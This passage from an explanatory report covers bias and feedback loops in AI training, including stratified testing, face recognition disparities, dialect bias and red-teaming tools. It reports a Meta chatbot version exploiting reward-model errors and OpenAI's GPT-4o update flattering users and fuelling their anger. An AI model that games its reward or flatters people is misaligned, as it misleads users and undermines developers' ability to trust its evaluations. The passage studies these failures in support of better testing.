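Users also seldom gave hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores. Filtering the training data barely helped. The researchers relied on the separate safety reward to offset the problem, but the table shows that safety violations still rose slightly.

Han and colleagues found that Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. If some groups use the assistant mainly for other purposes, they may have gained less from the cheerful tone and still lost some helpfulness. Showing that would require comparing groups of users, which the study did not do.

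### Fifteen versions of a character chatbot

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, built between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta tested eight of them after the public launch, each in a week-long trial with randomly chosen users, and seven increased engagement. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared answers. Meta also trained models to predict user actions such as continuing the conversation or giving a thumbs-up.

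Nie and colleagues found four distortions in these user signals:

- Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so the signal favoured wordy answers over useful questions.
- Thumbs-up ratings clustered at the end of conversations, where polite and flattering phrases are common, so the signal rewarded flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied with the activity, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A model could predict the rating by recognising the activity, without judging the answer.
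- The prediction models relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little on the latest answer.

Meta's version 12 is an example of optimising too hard. Before release, Meta used reward models to compare its answers with the previous version's. The reward model trained on user traffic rated version 12's answers higher in 70.7% of comparisons, above the 50% to 65% typical of successful versions, while the one trained on internal traffic did so in only 43.7%. In the live test, the number of people using the characters barely changed, and engagement depth, which measures how much active users engage, fell by 2.9%.

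Nie and colleagues concluded that the new version had exploited errors in the reward model. They set an upper limit of 65% on later win rates and began to treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning. They also avoided optimising directly for the user signals, using them only to help choose good training examples. Engagement rose again in the next three versions. This is encouraging, but three versions are too few to establish that 65% is the right limit, and other parts of the training also changed.

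Emoji use had also jumped around version 12, so Nie and colleagues tried removing all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model imitating earlier messages in each conversation. A company can therefore still amplify a habit that remains in its users' chat histories after cleaning up its reward model.

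The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in later live chats with 50% to 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing. It is therefore hard to avoid collecting new ratings, even though they introduce new distortions.

### English answers for Hindi speakers

In the clearest example of unequal treatment in Meta's study, the character model sometimes answered Hindi messages in English or added English translations that users hadn't requested. Nie and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward model, which scored English answers to Hindi messages too highly. Optimising the chatbot against that reward model would teach it to use the wrong language more often.

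Meta collected examples of the failure from real conversations and used them to retrain the chatbot. It also gathered extra comparisons to correct the reward model. On a deliberately difficult test set, the share of answers in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and the share with unrequested translations from 64.4% to 1.1%.

This is strong evidence that a targeted repair can work once a company knows which group and which failure to look for. It doesn't show how often Hindi speakers met the problem in ordinary use, since the test set was deliberately hard. It also doesn't show whether the repair lasted through later versions, or whether speakers of other languages had similar problems. The published engagement results combine all users, so readers can't use them to answer these questions.

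In one Meta experiment, three annotators judged each pair of responses, and the researchers could measure a reward model's progress more reliably on pairs where all three agreed. Testing only on those pairs removes careless judgments, but it can also remove honest disagreements between groups. A reward model could then score well on the test without learning what a minority prefers.

### The flattering version of GPT‑4o

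The best-known failure of this kind is the GPT‑4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025 and started to withdraw three days later. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, reinforced their doubts and negative emotions, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, it explained in a longer account that the update had combined the new reward based on thumbs ratings with several other changes, including better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the shift worse.

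Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations showed no serious problems, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. But OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and it did not measure sycophancy in the tests it used to decide on the launch. OpenAI chose the positive test results over the testers' impressions and released the model.

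OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The live test could not have settled the matter, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

The episode shows that optimising for ratings can harm a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but it gives little evidence of how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test of each change on its own. Research had a similar gap. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that studies had found that flattery increased after RLHF but had not established whether the reward, the optimisation method or both were responsible.

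Neither account compares demographic groups. A flattering model might do more harm to people who rely on it for emotional support or have less access to other advice, but the OpenAI episode provides no evidence either way.

### Giving groups separate weight

When the optimisation is strong, giving underrepresented raters more weight mostly changes which group benefits. In the earlier example, weighting the two groups equally would reduce the overall preference for style A from 60% to 45%. With β = 0.1, the model would then use style B in 88% of its answers. Members of the minority group would get the style they prefer 73% of the time, and members of the majority group only 35%.

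Ferrara and colleagues try to separate raters' bias from their judgment of quality. The company training the model names an attribute that should not matter, such as the gender of a name. Training estimates how strongly each rater favours that attribute and discounts their votes accordingly. If a rater who favours women's names chooses an answer signed with a man's name, the model learns more from that vote than from one that follows the bias.

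This removed 81% to 95% of the shift towards the favoured names, with no loss in quality as judged by another model. With the real raters, it removed about half the increase in length. A group-based version of distributionally robust optimisation, which concentrates on the highest losses, removed only 4% to 18% of the shift towards the favoured names. It is designed to handle differences between groups of raters, and most of these raters shared the same bias.

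The method can remove only a bias that the company has thought of and can detect in the text. When Ferrara and colleagues specified one of the two name biases, the other stayed in the model. The company also can't tell from the votes whether raters share a bias or the attribute really makes an answer better, so it has to decide how often the attribute should appear. By default, the method keeps the starting model's rate, along with any bias already in it. The most detailed version also estimates each rater's bias, and the researchers recommend treating those estimates as personal data.

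*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes scoring each answer relative to the rewards typical of one preference group. Suppose majority users usually give answers 0.8 and minority users usually give 0.4. If answers were compared with a common average of 0.6, training would discourage an answer that minority users score at 0.5. Comparing it with the minority's own average would instead encourage it, because 0.5 is higher than those users usually give.

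Another approach is to build a model that can represent a chosen group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) looks for answers on which minority raters disagree with a general reward model, and treats those disagreements as the best evidence of what distinguishes the group. A test based on unanimous ratings would discard these cases.

Tailoring models to groups has drawbacks too. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) reports that the same training with the same amount of data helped some groups more than others. The training also changed how sycophantic the models were, by amounts that varied between groups, even on questions that gave no hint of the user's background. A company that tailors models to reduce one disparity could therefore create another.

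People within a group also disagree. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) trained models on balanced sets of ratings from different demographic groups and found substantial variation within the groups. In the example above, a model tuned strongly to each group would use style B for almost everyone in the minority group. That suits the 80% who prefer B, but the 20% who prefer A would almost never get it. Letting individuals choose a style avoids this problem, and after the GPT‑4o episode OpenAI said it was working on offering a choice of default personalities.

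A company could also stop training on user feedback altogether, but it would lose useful information. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked language models to improve faulty answers with and without a user's written feedback. On real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without it, and the smaller model 53% and 26%. These figures are rough because human checkers often disagreed with the automated judge that decided whether an answer was fixed, but the models also did better with feedback in tests with planted errors.

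Having another model rate the answers would not fully replace users. In real cases where only the version written with feedback fixed the problem, a strong language model acting as judge preferred that version just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

Written feedback also makes it possible to separate corrections from tastes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort the comments and found that about 48% would apply to anyone who asked the same question. Others reflected what one person wanted, such as a vegan version of a pasta recipe. A thumbs-down on the original recipe would not show whether the recipe contained a mistake or the user wanted a vegan one.

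## Test sets stratified by demographic group

Suppose an update raises a product's accuracy from 90% to 91% for 95% of its users and lowers it from 90% to 80% for the other 5%. Average accuracy still rises, to 90.45%. A company that tracks only the average will count the update as an improvement, although the smaller group now gets twice as many errors. The average would fall only if that group's accuracy dropped below 71%.

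A stratified test set exposes the loss because it contains enough examples from each group to measure that group separately.

### Building the test

The company first decides which groups matter for its product, such as age bands, dialects or skin types, and which intersections, or combinations of groups, to test, such as older women. It then samples each group separately, because a random sample of all users would contain few people from small groups. For every group it calculates the same metric, such as the share of correct answers, with an interval showing how far chance could have moved the result. Finally, it runs the old and new versions of the model on the same examples and compares their results for each group.

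The number of examples depends on how small a difference the company wants to detect. For two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard formula is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *n* is the number of examples in each of the two samples. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists.

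To distinguish 90% accuracy from 85%, the company needs 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 examples per group. If a group makes up 5% of traffic, a random sample would need about 13,600 examples to include that many from the group. The number needed per group falls to about 200 for distinguishing 90% from 80%, and rises to about 3,800 for 90% from 88%.

Comparing two versions of a model on the same examples takes fewer examples than using a separate sample for each, because only answers that change between right and wrong affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose that, on 680 examples from one group, the new version breaks 44 correct answers and fixes 10 wrong ones. Accuracy has fallen by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. With separate samples, the margin would be 3.5 points. If answers change at these rates, about 250 shared examples give 80% power to detect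 the drop.

A stratified test set deliberately over-represents small groups, so the company has to weight each group's results by that group's share of users to get an overall figure.

### Small intersections and false alarms

The number of groups grows quickly when a company combines categories. *FRTE Demographics*, a public table of face recognition results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Combining these gives 50 groups, so a test set would need 34,000 examples to have 680 for each group.

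If a company tests 50 groups and each comparison has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92% even when nothing is wrong with the model. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Flagging a group then takes much stronger evidence, so the company needs about 1,500 examples per group instead of 680 to keep the same chance of detecting a real problem.

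Ranking groups by their results has the same problem. If a model is 90% accurate for all 50 groups and the company tests 100 examples from each, the lowest score will typically be about 83%. A cheaper approach than the Bonferroni correction is to treat the first round as a screening test and use new examples to retest only the groups with suspicious results.

Sometimes a group has too few examples for a reliable test. Wang and colleagues, who studied automated marking of California science tests, found that a typical smaller question had about 200 answers from pupils still learning English. On about 60% of these questions, ten or fewer of those answers earned the top mark. If developers set aside a fifth of the data for testing, as is common, they would have about three or fewer top-scoring answers from this group, and accuracy on three answers can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

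The researchers avoided this by choosing five questions with far more answers, but the smallest test set still contained only about 107 top-scoring answers by learners. Combining similar groups or questions gives larger samples but can hide a problem that affects only one of them.

### Gender Shades

The best-known stratified test comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which examined commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people in photos as men or women. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. One from the US government included 500 people, only 22 of them darker-skinned women.

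The researchers collected photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. About 270 were darker-skinned women. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type. The table shows the percentage of each group that the software got wrong.

| Software | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
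|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A system's average error depends heavily on the mix of people in the test set. If IBM's error rate for each group had stayed the same but the mix had matched the US government's set, its overall error would have been about 5% instead of 12%. The government's set also had only 22 darker-skinned women, so IBM's error rate for them would have had a margin of error of 20 points either way. With 270, the margin is about 6 points.

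The results also show why it matters to test combinations of traits, such as skin type and gender. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but nearly all of those errors were on women. Testing by skin type alone would have made the software appear to work badly for darker-skinned men too.

Photos from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, which could have explained some of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed the South African photos separately, since these were of consistently good quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. The pattern was the same, and all of Microsoft's errors in this group were on darker-skinned women.

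### Whether the companies improved

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named.

All three original companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. Overall error had also fallen, by 6 to 8 percentage points, so the companies had not narrowed the gap by making results worse for everyone else. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

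This is good evidence that a stratified test can prompt a repair, although it doesn't prove that the publicity caused the improvement. Nobody measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so it is unknown how fast they were improving without being named. The companies had not received the photos, but the original paper explained how to rebuild the set, so some of the gains may be specific to official portraits.

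The choice of metric can hide a disparity, as it did in IBM's own test. On a replica of the test set, the company reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM had counted only results in which the software was at least 99% confident. In the original study, IBM's software had been least confident about darker-skinned women, so this rule would tend to leave out the group with the most errors.

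### Face recognition now

Guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising who they are, and progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the other. Face recognition software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and counts them as a match if the score exceeds a threshold. It can miss a real match or falsely match two different people.

In a large 2019 study, NIST found that most face recognition algorithms worked better for some demographic groups than for others. The disparities persist in NIST's latest results for comparing two photos, even though the leading algorithms have changed, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

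Error rates can differ widely between demographic groups. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) reports results for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35. The algorithm falsely matched photos of two different men about once in 24,000 comparisons when both were born in Poland, and about once in 1,550, or 15 times as often, when both were born in Ghana. The threshold was the same for both groups, because a working system usually cannot adjust it to the person in the photo.

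The two kinds of error also tend to have different causes, according to NIST. Missed matches depend strongly on photo quality, and poor lighting can affect dark and fair skin differently. False matches differ between groups even when the photos are good, possibly because the training data contained too few people from some groups. Better cameras could therefore reduce missed matches without removing the disparity in false matches.

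When the software searches a whole database, the results also depend on who is in it. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives one example in which the false-alarm rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and another in which it is at most three times as high. The test database contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had about 3.4 times as many women from her own region to be confused with. If most false matches occur within a region, group size explains a factor of 3.4 in the 200-fold difference, leaving a factor of about 60. A company that uses a different database would have to repeat the test.

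### From a measured gap to a repair in language models

Many chatbot answers have no single correct label, so a stratified test may have to compare ratings from different groups of people. Petrova and colleagues measured disparities between age groups this way but didn't try to reduce them.

Wang and colleagues found that their scoring model, based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, amplified the gap in top marks. They then created extra examples of excellent answers by English learners, which the model's training data lacked.

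Their method, BRIDGE, starts with a top-scoring answer by a native speaker. GPT‑4o rewrites the answer in a learner's style but keeps the scientific content. Another model then discards rewrites that don't look like real pupils' work. The researchers added 20 of the remaining answers to the training data for each question and compared the results with those from other ways of adding 20 answers. The table shows BiasAmp, where zero means no amplification.

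| Answers added to the training data | Average BiasAmp, five questions | BiasAmp on question 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0119 | 0.0156 |
| Copies of learners' top answers | 0.0117 | 0.0200 |
| Paraphrases of learners' top answers | 0.0131 | 0.0223 |
| New real answers by learners | 0.0090 | 0.0170 |
| BRIDGE | 0.0067 | 0.0170 |

BRIDGE reduced the average amplification by 44%, and overall accuracy changed by less than 0.25 percentage points on every question. Copies and paraphrases had little effect or made things worse, probably because they only repeated the few examples the model already had.

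But the improvement was uneven. Wang and colleagues report statistically significant reductions in amplification on two questions. Every method slightly increased amplification on question 4, which had the most to begin with. Their most striking result was on one question, where the amount by which the model widened the gap in average scores fell by 93%, from 0.0134 to 0.0009, but results for that question varied by about 0.017 between training runs.

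BRIDGE also assumes that an answer's content can be separated from its style, which may not be true in a test where language skills count towards the mark. Because BiasAmp treats the human marks as correct, it cannot detect unfairness in those marks.

### Stratified tests over repeated updates

Stratified tests have detected disparities that averages hid, and developers have used the results to reduce them, as Meta did for Hindi speakers. But none of these studies examined whether stratified testing keeps a disparity small while a model continues to learn from its users. Gender Shades and its follow-up measured the software on two dates, and Wang and colleagues did not feed the repaired model's marks into another round of training.

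NIST's programme comes closest, because the agency repeats its group-by-group tests when companies submit new versions. In its tests of software that estimates people's ages, Innovatrics reduced its average error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Cognitec also reduced its error for East African women. Repeated tests can therefore track progress for a particular group, but the companies decided when to submit new versions, and the results don't show whether any of them retrained on users' reactions.

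Researchers who trained chains of models on their own output measured results for each group after each round, but they did not use those measurements to decide whether the next model should go ahead. A direct test would run two copies of the same feedback loop, each with a release gate, which is a condition that an update must meet before it replaces the current model. One gate would be based on average accuracy and the other on results for each group. After many updates, researchers could compare the disparities between groups in the two loops.

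### Missing, inferred and disputed group labels

A company needs to know people's ethnicity to divide its test results by ethnicity, and collecting that information can be legally difficult. EU data-protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets makers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict safeguards.

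The company doesn't need this information about every customer, though. It can recruit a few hundred people from each group who agree to provide it, as the PRISM researchers did for chatbot ratings. The main weakness is that paid participants may use the product differently from real customers. Consent also matters. After Gender Shades, IBM built a dataset of more varied faces from Flickr photos, although the people in them had not agreed to the photos being used for face recognition.

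Testers can also infer group membership from names, faces or writing style. Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could pick out the English learner's answer from a random pair with the same mark about 80% of the time. But errors in the inferred labels tend to make a disparity look smaller than it is.

Suppose a product is 90% accurate for the 9,500 users in group A and 80% accurate for the 500 in group B. A classifier used to infer each user's group correctly identifies 400 members of group B, but also puts 475 members of group A in that group. More than half of the inferred group B then consists of people from group A. The product's measured accuracy for the inferred group B is 85.4%, and the measured gap between the groups is 4.5 points instead of 10.

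The company can correct for the classifier's mistakes if it knows how often they occur, for instance from a small sample of people who stated their group. This works only if the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the product's mistakes, and they may not be. For example, if the classifier recognises only speakers with a strong dialect, a speech recogniser could look worse for the whole group than it is.

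The categories are also open to dispute. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type instead of race because skin colour varies widely within racial groups, and racial categories differ between countries and change over time. But the scale they used has six types, three of which can apply to people seen as white, so it describes darker skin only coarsely. They also labelled everyone as male or female because the software did, and they acknowledge that this does not address transgender identities.

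NIST has no detailed data on ethnicity for its database searches, so it uses country of birth instead. It chose countries with little recent migration from other continents, which excludes places such as the United States, Britain and France. Its figures for people born in West Africa therefore don't directly measure how well the software works for Black Americans.

No set of categories suits every product. Testers can reasonably choose the characteristic most likely to cause failures, such as skin type for a camera or dialect for a speech recogniser, and check whether the results change when people are grouped differently.

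The law may not use the same categories as the test. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) explains that EU law prohibits discrimination on listed grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. It is unsettled whether the EU's top court recognises discrimination that arises only from a combination of grounds, such as being an older woman. A company could therefore find a disparity affecting such a group without having a clear legal duty to fix it.

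### When fairness metrics conflict

Even with perfect labels, a model can be fair on one metric and unfair on another. Suppose 30% of pupils in group A and 10% in group B deserve the top mark. In both groups, a scoring model gives it to 80% of deserving pupils and 5% of the others. The error rates are equal, but out of 1,000 pupils in each group, 275 in group A and 125 in group B receive the top mark. Of the pupils who receive it, 87% in group A deserve it, compared with only 64% in group B.

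When the groups' true rates differ, an imperfect model generally can't equalise both the error rates and the reliability of the top mark, even with more data. Meding warns that this allows "fairness hacking", in which a developer picks whichever metric makes the system look fair.

Specialists don't agree on one definition of fairness. For *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (2024), Freiberger and Buchmann interviewed 14 experts, mostly from companies that work with language technology. Four described fairness as equal outcomes for people in comparable circumstances, five as a result that stays the same when only the person's group changes, and six as some form of inclusiveness. Some gave more than one answer.

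A single number that summarizes error rates across many groups can also mislead. NIST publishes a measure that divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all groups' rates, with lower values meaning more equal results. Suppose an algorithm has an error rate of 1 in 10,000 for seven groups and 16 in 10,000 for the eighth. The measure is then 11.3. If the rate rises to 16 in 10,000 for three more groups, the measure improves to 4, although the algorithm has become worse for three groups and better for none. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports that research by the testing company Fime and academic partners found no single metric that can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition.

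A company can limit these problems by publishing each group's results alongside any summary, and by choosing its main metric before seeing the results. The choice should depend on which error does more harm. In live surveillance, a false match can get an innocent person detained, so the false-match rate matters most. When face recognition controls entry to a building, a missed match usually means another attempt, though people in a group that regularly has to retry still have good reason to complain.

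## Adversarial testing on edge cases

A stratified test set measures how often a product fails for each group on ordinary inputs, but it can miss rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice when older users ask in dialect about mixing two particular medicines, and one in 5,000 of the group's messages is such a question. A random sample of 680 messages, enough to detect a 5-point drop in accuracy, has a 13% chance of including at least one such question. An unusual input like this, or a rare combination of user and situation, is called an edge case. In adversarial testing, people or programs search for inputs that make the product fail.

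The search can show that a failure exists, but not how common it is. A tester who tries 200 prompts and gets 40 biased answers has not shown that the product is biased 20% of the time, because the tester chose prompts that seemed likely to cause trouble. The number of attempts matters too. If a prompt produces a biased answer with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one in *K* attempts is

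1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a prompt that has a 1% chance of producing a failure on each attempt, and so a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 attempts. Two teams could report 1% and 98% for the same prompt, depending on how many attempts they count. To learn how many users a failure affects, the company has to check a random sample of real use.

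### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ only in a cue to group membership, such as a name or a dialect. If the group should make no difference to the answer, a consistent difference between the two answers is evidence of bias, even when the tester doesn't know the right answer.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested pairs of messages like this one. In the first version, a user writes "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" and asks whether to see a doctor, yes or no. The second version replaces "I have had" with "I done had", a feature of African American English. Both versions should get the same advice because they describe the same symptom.

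A model's answers can vary from one run to the next, so the tester sends each version many times. Suppose the model says yes in 90 of 100 runs for the standard version and 75 of 100 for the dialect version. The gap is 75% − 90%, or −15 percentage points. The tester then repeats the comparison with other symptoms, with these invented results:

| Symptom | Yes, Standard American English | Yes, African American English | Gap (points) | Size of gap |
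|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | 90% | 75% | −15 | 15 |
| Poor sleep | 40% | 60% | +20 | 20 |
| Cough | 70% | 60% | −10 | 10 |
| Sore knee | 50% | 55% | +5 | 5 |
| Average | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0 | 12.5 |

The average gap is zero because the differences cancel out, even though dialect strongly affected the advice about weight loss and sleep. To avoid this problem, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, also calculate a counterfactual fairness gap, which ignores the direction of each difference:

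counterfactual fairness gap = average of |score for one version − score for the other|

In the example, the gap is 12.5 points. But the gap can never be negative, so random variation makes it positive even for an unbiased model. With 100 runs per version, chance alone would produce a gap of about 5 points here. A tester can check this by comparing two batches of runs on the same version.

### What dialect tests have found

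The best-known study of this kind, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), borrows a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. It gave 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and Standard American English and asked about their writers. The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. For murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% of cases with Standard American English.

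No court decides cases this way, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts. They also combine 2,019 pairs of tweets matched in meaning with unmatched tweets, so differences in subject matter may explain part of the gap. But Hofmann and colleagues report consistent results for both kinds.

When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the answers were much more favourable. GPT-4's strongest associations with African Americans included "intelligent" and "ambitious", while its associations with the dialect included "suspicious" and "aggressive". Training with human feedback seems to have affected only the direct answers. GPT-3.5, which had this training, expressed more positive stereotypes about African Americans than GPT-3, which lacked it, but its associations with the dialect were not significantly better.

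Newer models have the same problem. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5, yes-or-no questions about short texts in both dialects. On average, the models called the African American English version professional in tone 77 percentage points less often, and its writer hireable 31 points less often. Every model showed a gap in the same direction on both questions. The hireability gap is more worrying, because whether a tone is professional is partly a matter of social convention. Törnberg constructed the texts from a list of dialect features and used only 15 pairs for these questions, so the gaps could differ for people's own writing.

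A test based on names would have given the opposite impression. All 19 models rated people with Black-associated names as slightly more hireable than people with white-associated names, by 3 points on average. Törnberg, who could not check how developers had trained the models, suggests that they overcorrected for the most familiar test of hiring bias.

The format of the test also affects how much bias appears. Kondapally and colleagues had three models rate tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness, first separately and then with the two dialects side by side. The bias was generally larger in the side-by-side format, with an average effect 52% stronger for DeepSeek-V3. A company whose product ranks job applicants against each other could therefore underestimate the product's bias by testing applications one at a time. Naming the dialect in the prompt often increased the bias too,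 whereas models in the earlier study spoke well of African Americans when asked directly.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six models tested favoured continuations in Standard American English even when the preceding text was in African American English. If a writing tool suggested such continuations, users accepted them, and the company trained on the finished texts, each new training set would contain less of the dialect.

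### Templates that vary one feature

A template is a prompt with slots that a program fills in, such as "My name is [name]. How should I ask for a raise?" A single template can produce thousands of tests. Tonneau and colleagues combined 185 symptom descriptions with 24 ways of asking whether to seek care to make 4,440 healthcare prompts, before adding any cues to race or gender.

CheckList, a testing framework from 2020, organises such tests into three types. Minimum functionality tests check simple cases that a model should always get right. Invariance tests change the input in a way that should not affect the result, such as swapping a name. Directional tests change the input in a way that should change the result in a known direction. For example, adding a complaint to a review should not make its predicted rating more positive.

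Templates can show where a bias occurs because they change one detail of a prompt, such as a name, and keep the rest the same. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) put Chilean names that signal gender or social class in front of requests for advice in nine areas of life. Most differences were small, but job advice stood out. GPT-4o mini used a more positive tone with high-status names, Qwen-2.5 did so with low-status names, and the newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. A company therefore can't assume that a test result still holds after it switches models. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the researchers did not correct for the number of areas, models and measures they compared.

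Templates test only the features that someone thinks to vary. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes a team whose software detected tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had used templates to check that swapping one name for another made no difference, but had never replaced the name with "I". The software failed on that change, and adding more names to the template would not have revealed the failure.

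### Human red-teaming

In red-teaming, people try to make a product fail in any way they can think of, to find biases that nobody has written a template for. The Stanford chapter describes a trade-off between coverage and depth. With 50 hours of work, a company could have 50 people test many kinds of failure for an hour each, or five experts spend ten hours each on a single kind. The experts are more likely to find failures that appear only after a long and careful conversation.

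A written test plan makes the results easier to interpret. It lists the groups and kinds of failure to test, the minimum number of tests for each, and what counts as a failure. Without a plan, a company that finds no bias against disabled users can't tell whether the product is fair to them or nobody tested for bias.

The plan should also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive will pass a test that counts only offensive answers. Refusal rates may also differ between groups. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two models refused more often when users said they were Black. When the request was in dialect, the models refused less but gave more negative, less filtered answers, so a tester who counted only refusals would have concluded that the dialect speakers were better off.

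Testers can also share blind spots. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked 24 Americans, half progressive and half conservative, to find acceptable political statements that a content-moderation tool wrongly scored as toxic. Each person did this once for their own side and once posing as someone from the other side, in random order. Other participants judged whether they could see themselves posting the statements meant to reflect their own politics. They approved statements by people who shared their views about twice as often as statements by people pretending to share them.

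This experiment compared political groups, but testers who imitate a dialect they don't speak probably have the same problem. Developers can address this by recruiting both testers from the groups that the product might treat badly and professional reviewers who know the field.

### Generating tests automatically: AdaTest

AdaTest, a tool that Ribeiro and Lundberg built at Microsoft Research, used a language model to write tests, because people are slow to invent tests but quick to recognise good ones. The user started with a few tests on a topic, and GPT-3 wrote many more like them. AdaTest ran these on the product and listed the most likely failures first. The user kept the valid ones, and GPT-3 used them as examples for the next round, so the tests moved towards inputs that the product handled badly. The researchers found that Microsoft's own sentiment software classified "I am a racial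 minority" as negative, a type of failure that an earlier set of CheckList tests had missed.

In the user study, ten experts searched for failures in two models for eight minutes at a time. They found about five times as many per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. The 24 people in the political experiment, who had no technical background, found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with a simpler tool that showed the model's prediction as they typed. They always used the simpler tool first, so practice probably contributed to the increase. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice can account for at most a 2.5-fold increase, leaving a fourfold improvement. The study counted failures but didn't measure how serious they were.

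AdaTest also found problems that human testers had missed. One company team used it on software that matches text to videos. Outside red teams had already reviewed the software several times, but one short session with AdaTest revealed new gender bias.

Automated testing often uses another model to judge which answers are failures, and this judge's errors can create a false disparity between groups. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers to each of two groups are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of these. If it also wrongly flags 3% of the harmless answers to one group and 8% of those to the other, the measured failure rates will be 4.7% and 9.6%. This could easily happen with dialect, since 18 of the 19 models in Törnberg's study rated texts in African American English as more toxic. People therefore need to check a sample of the judge's decisions from each group.

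### When identity comes through conversation or memory

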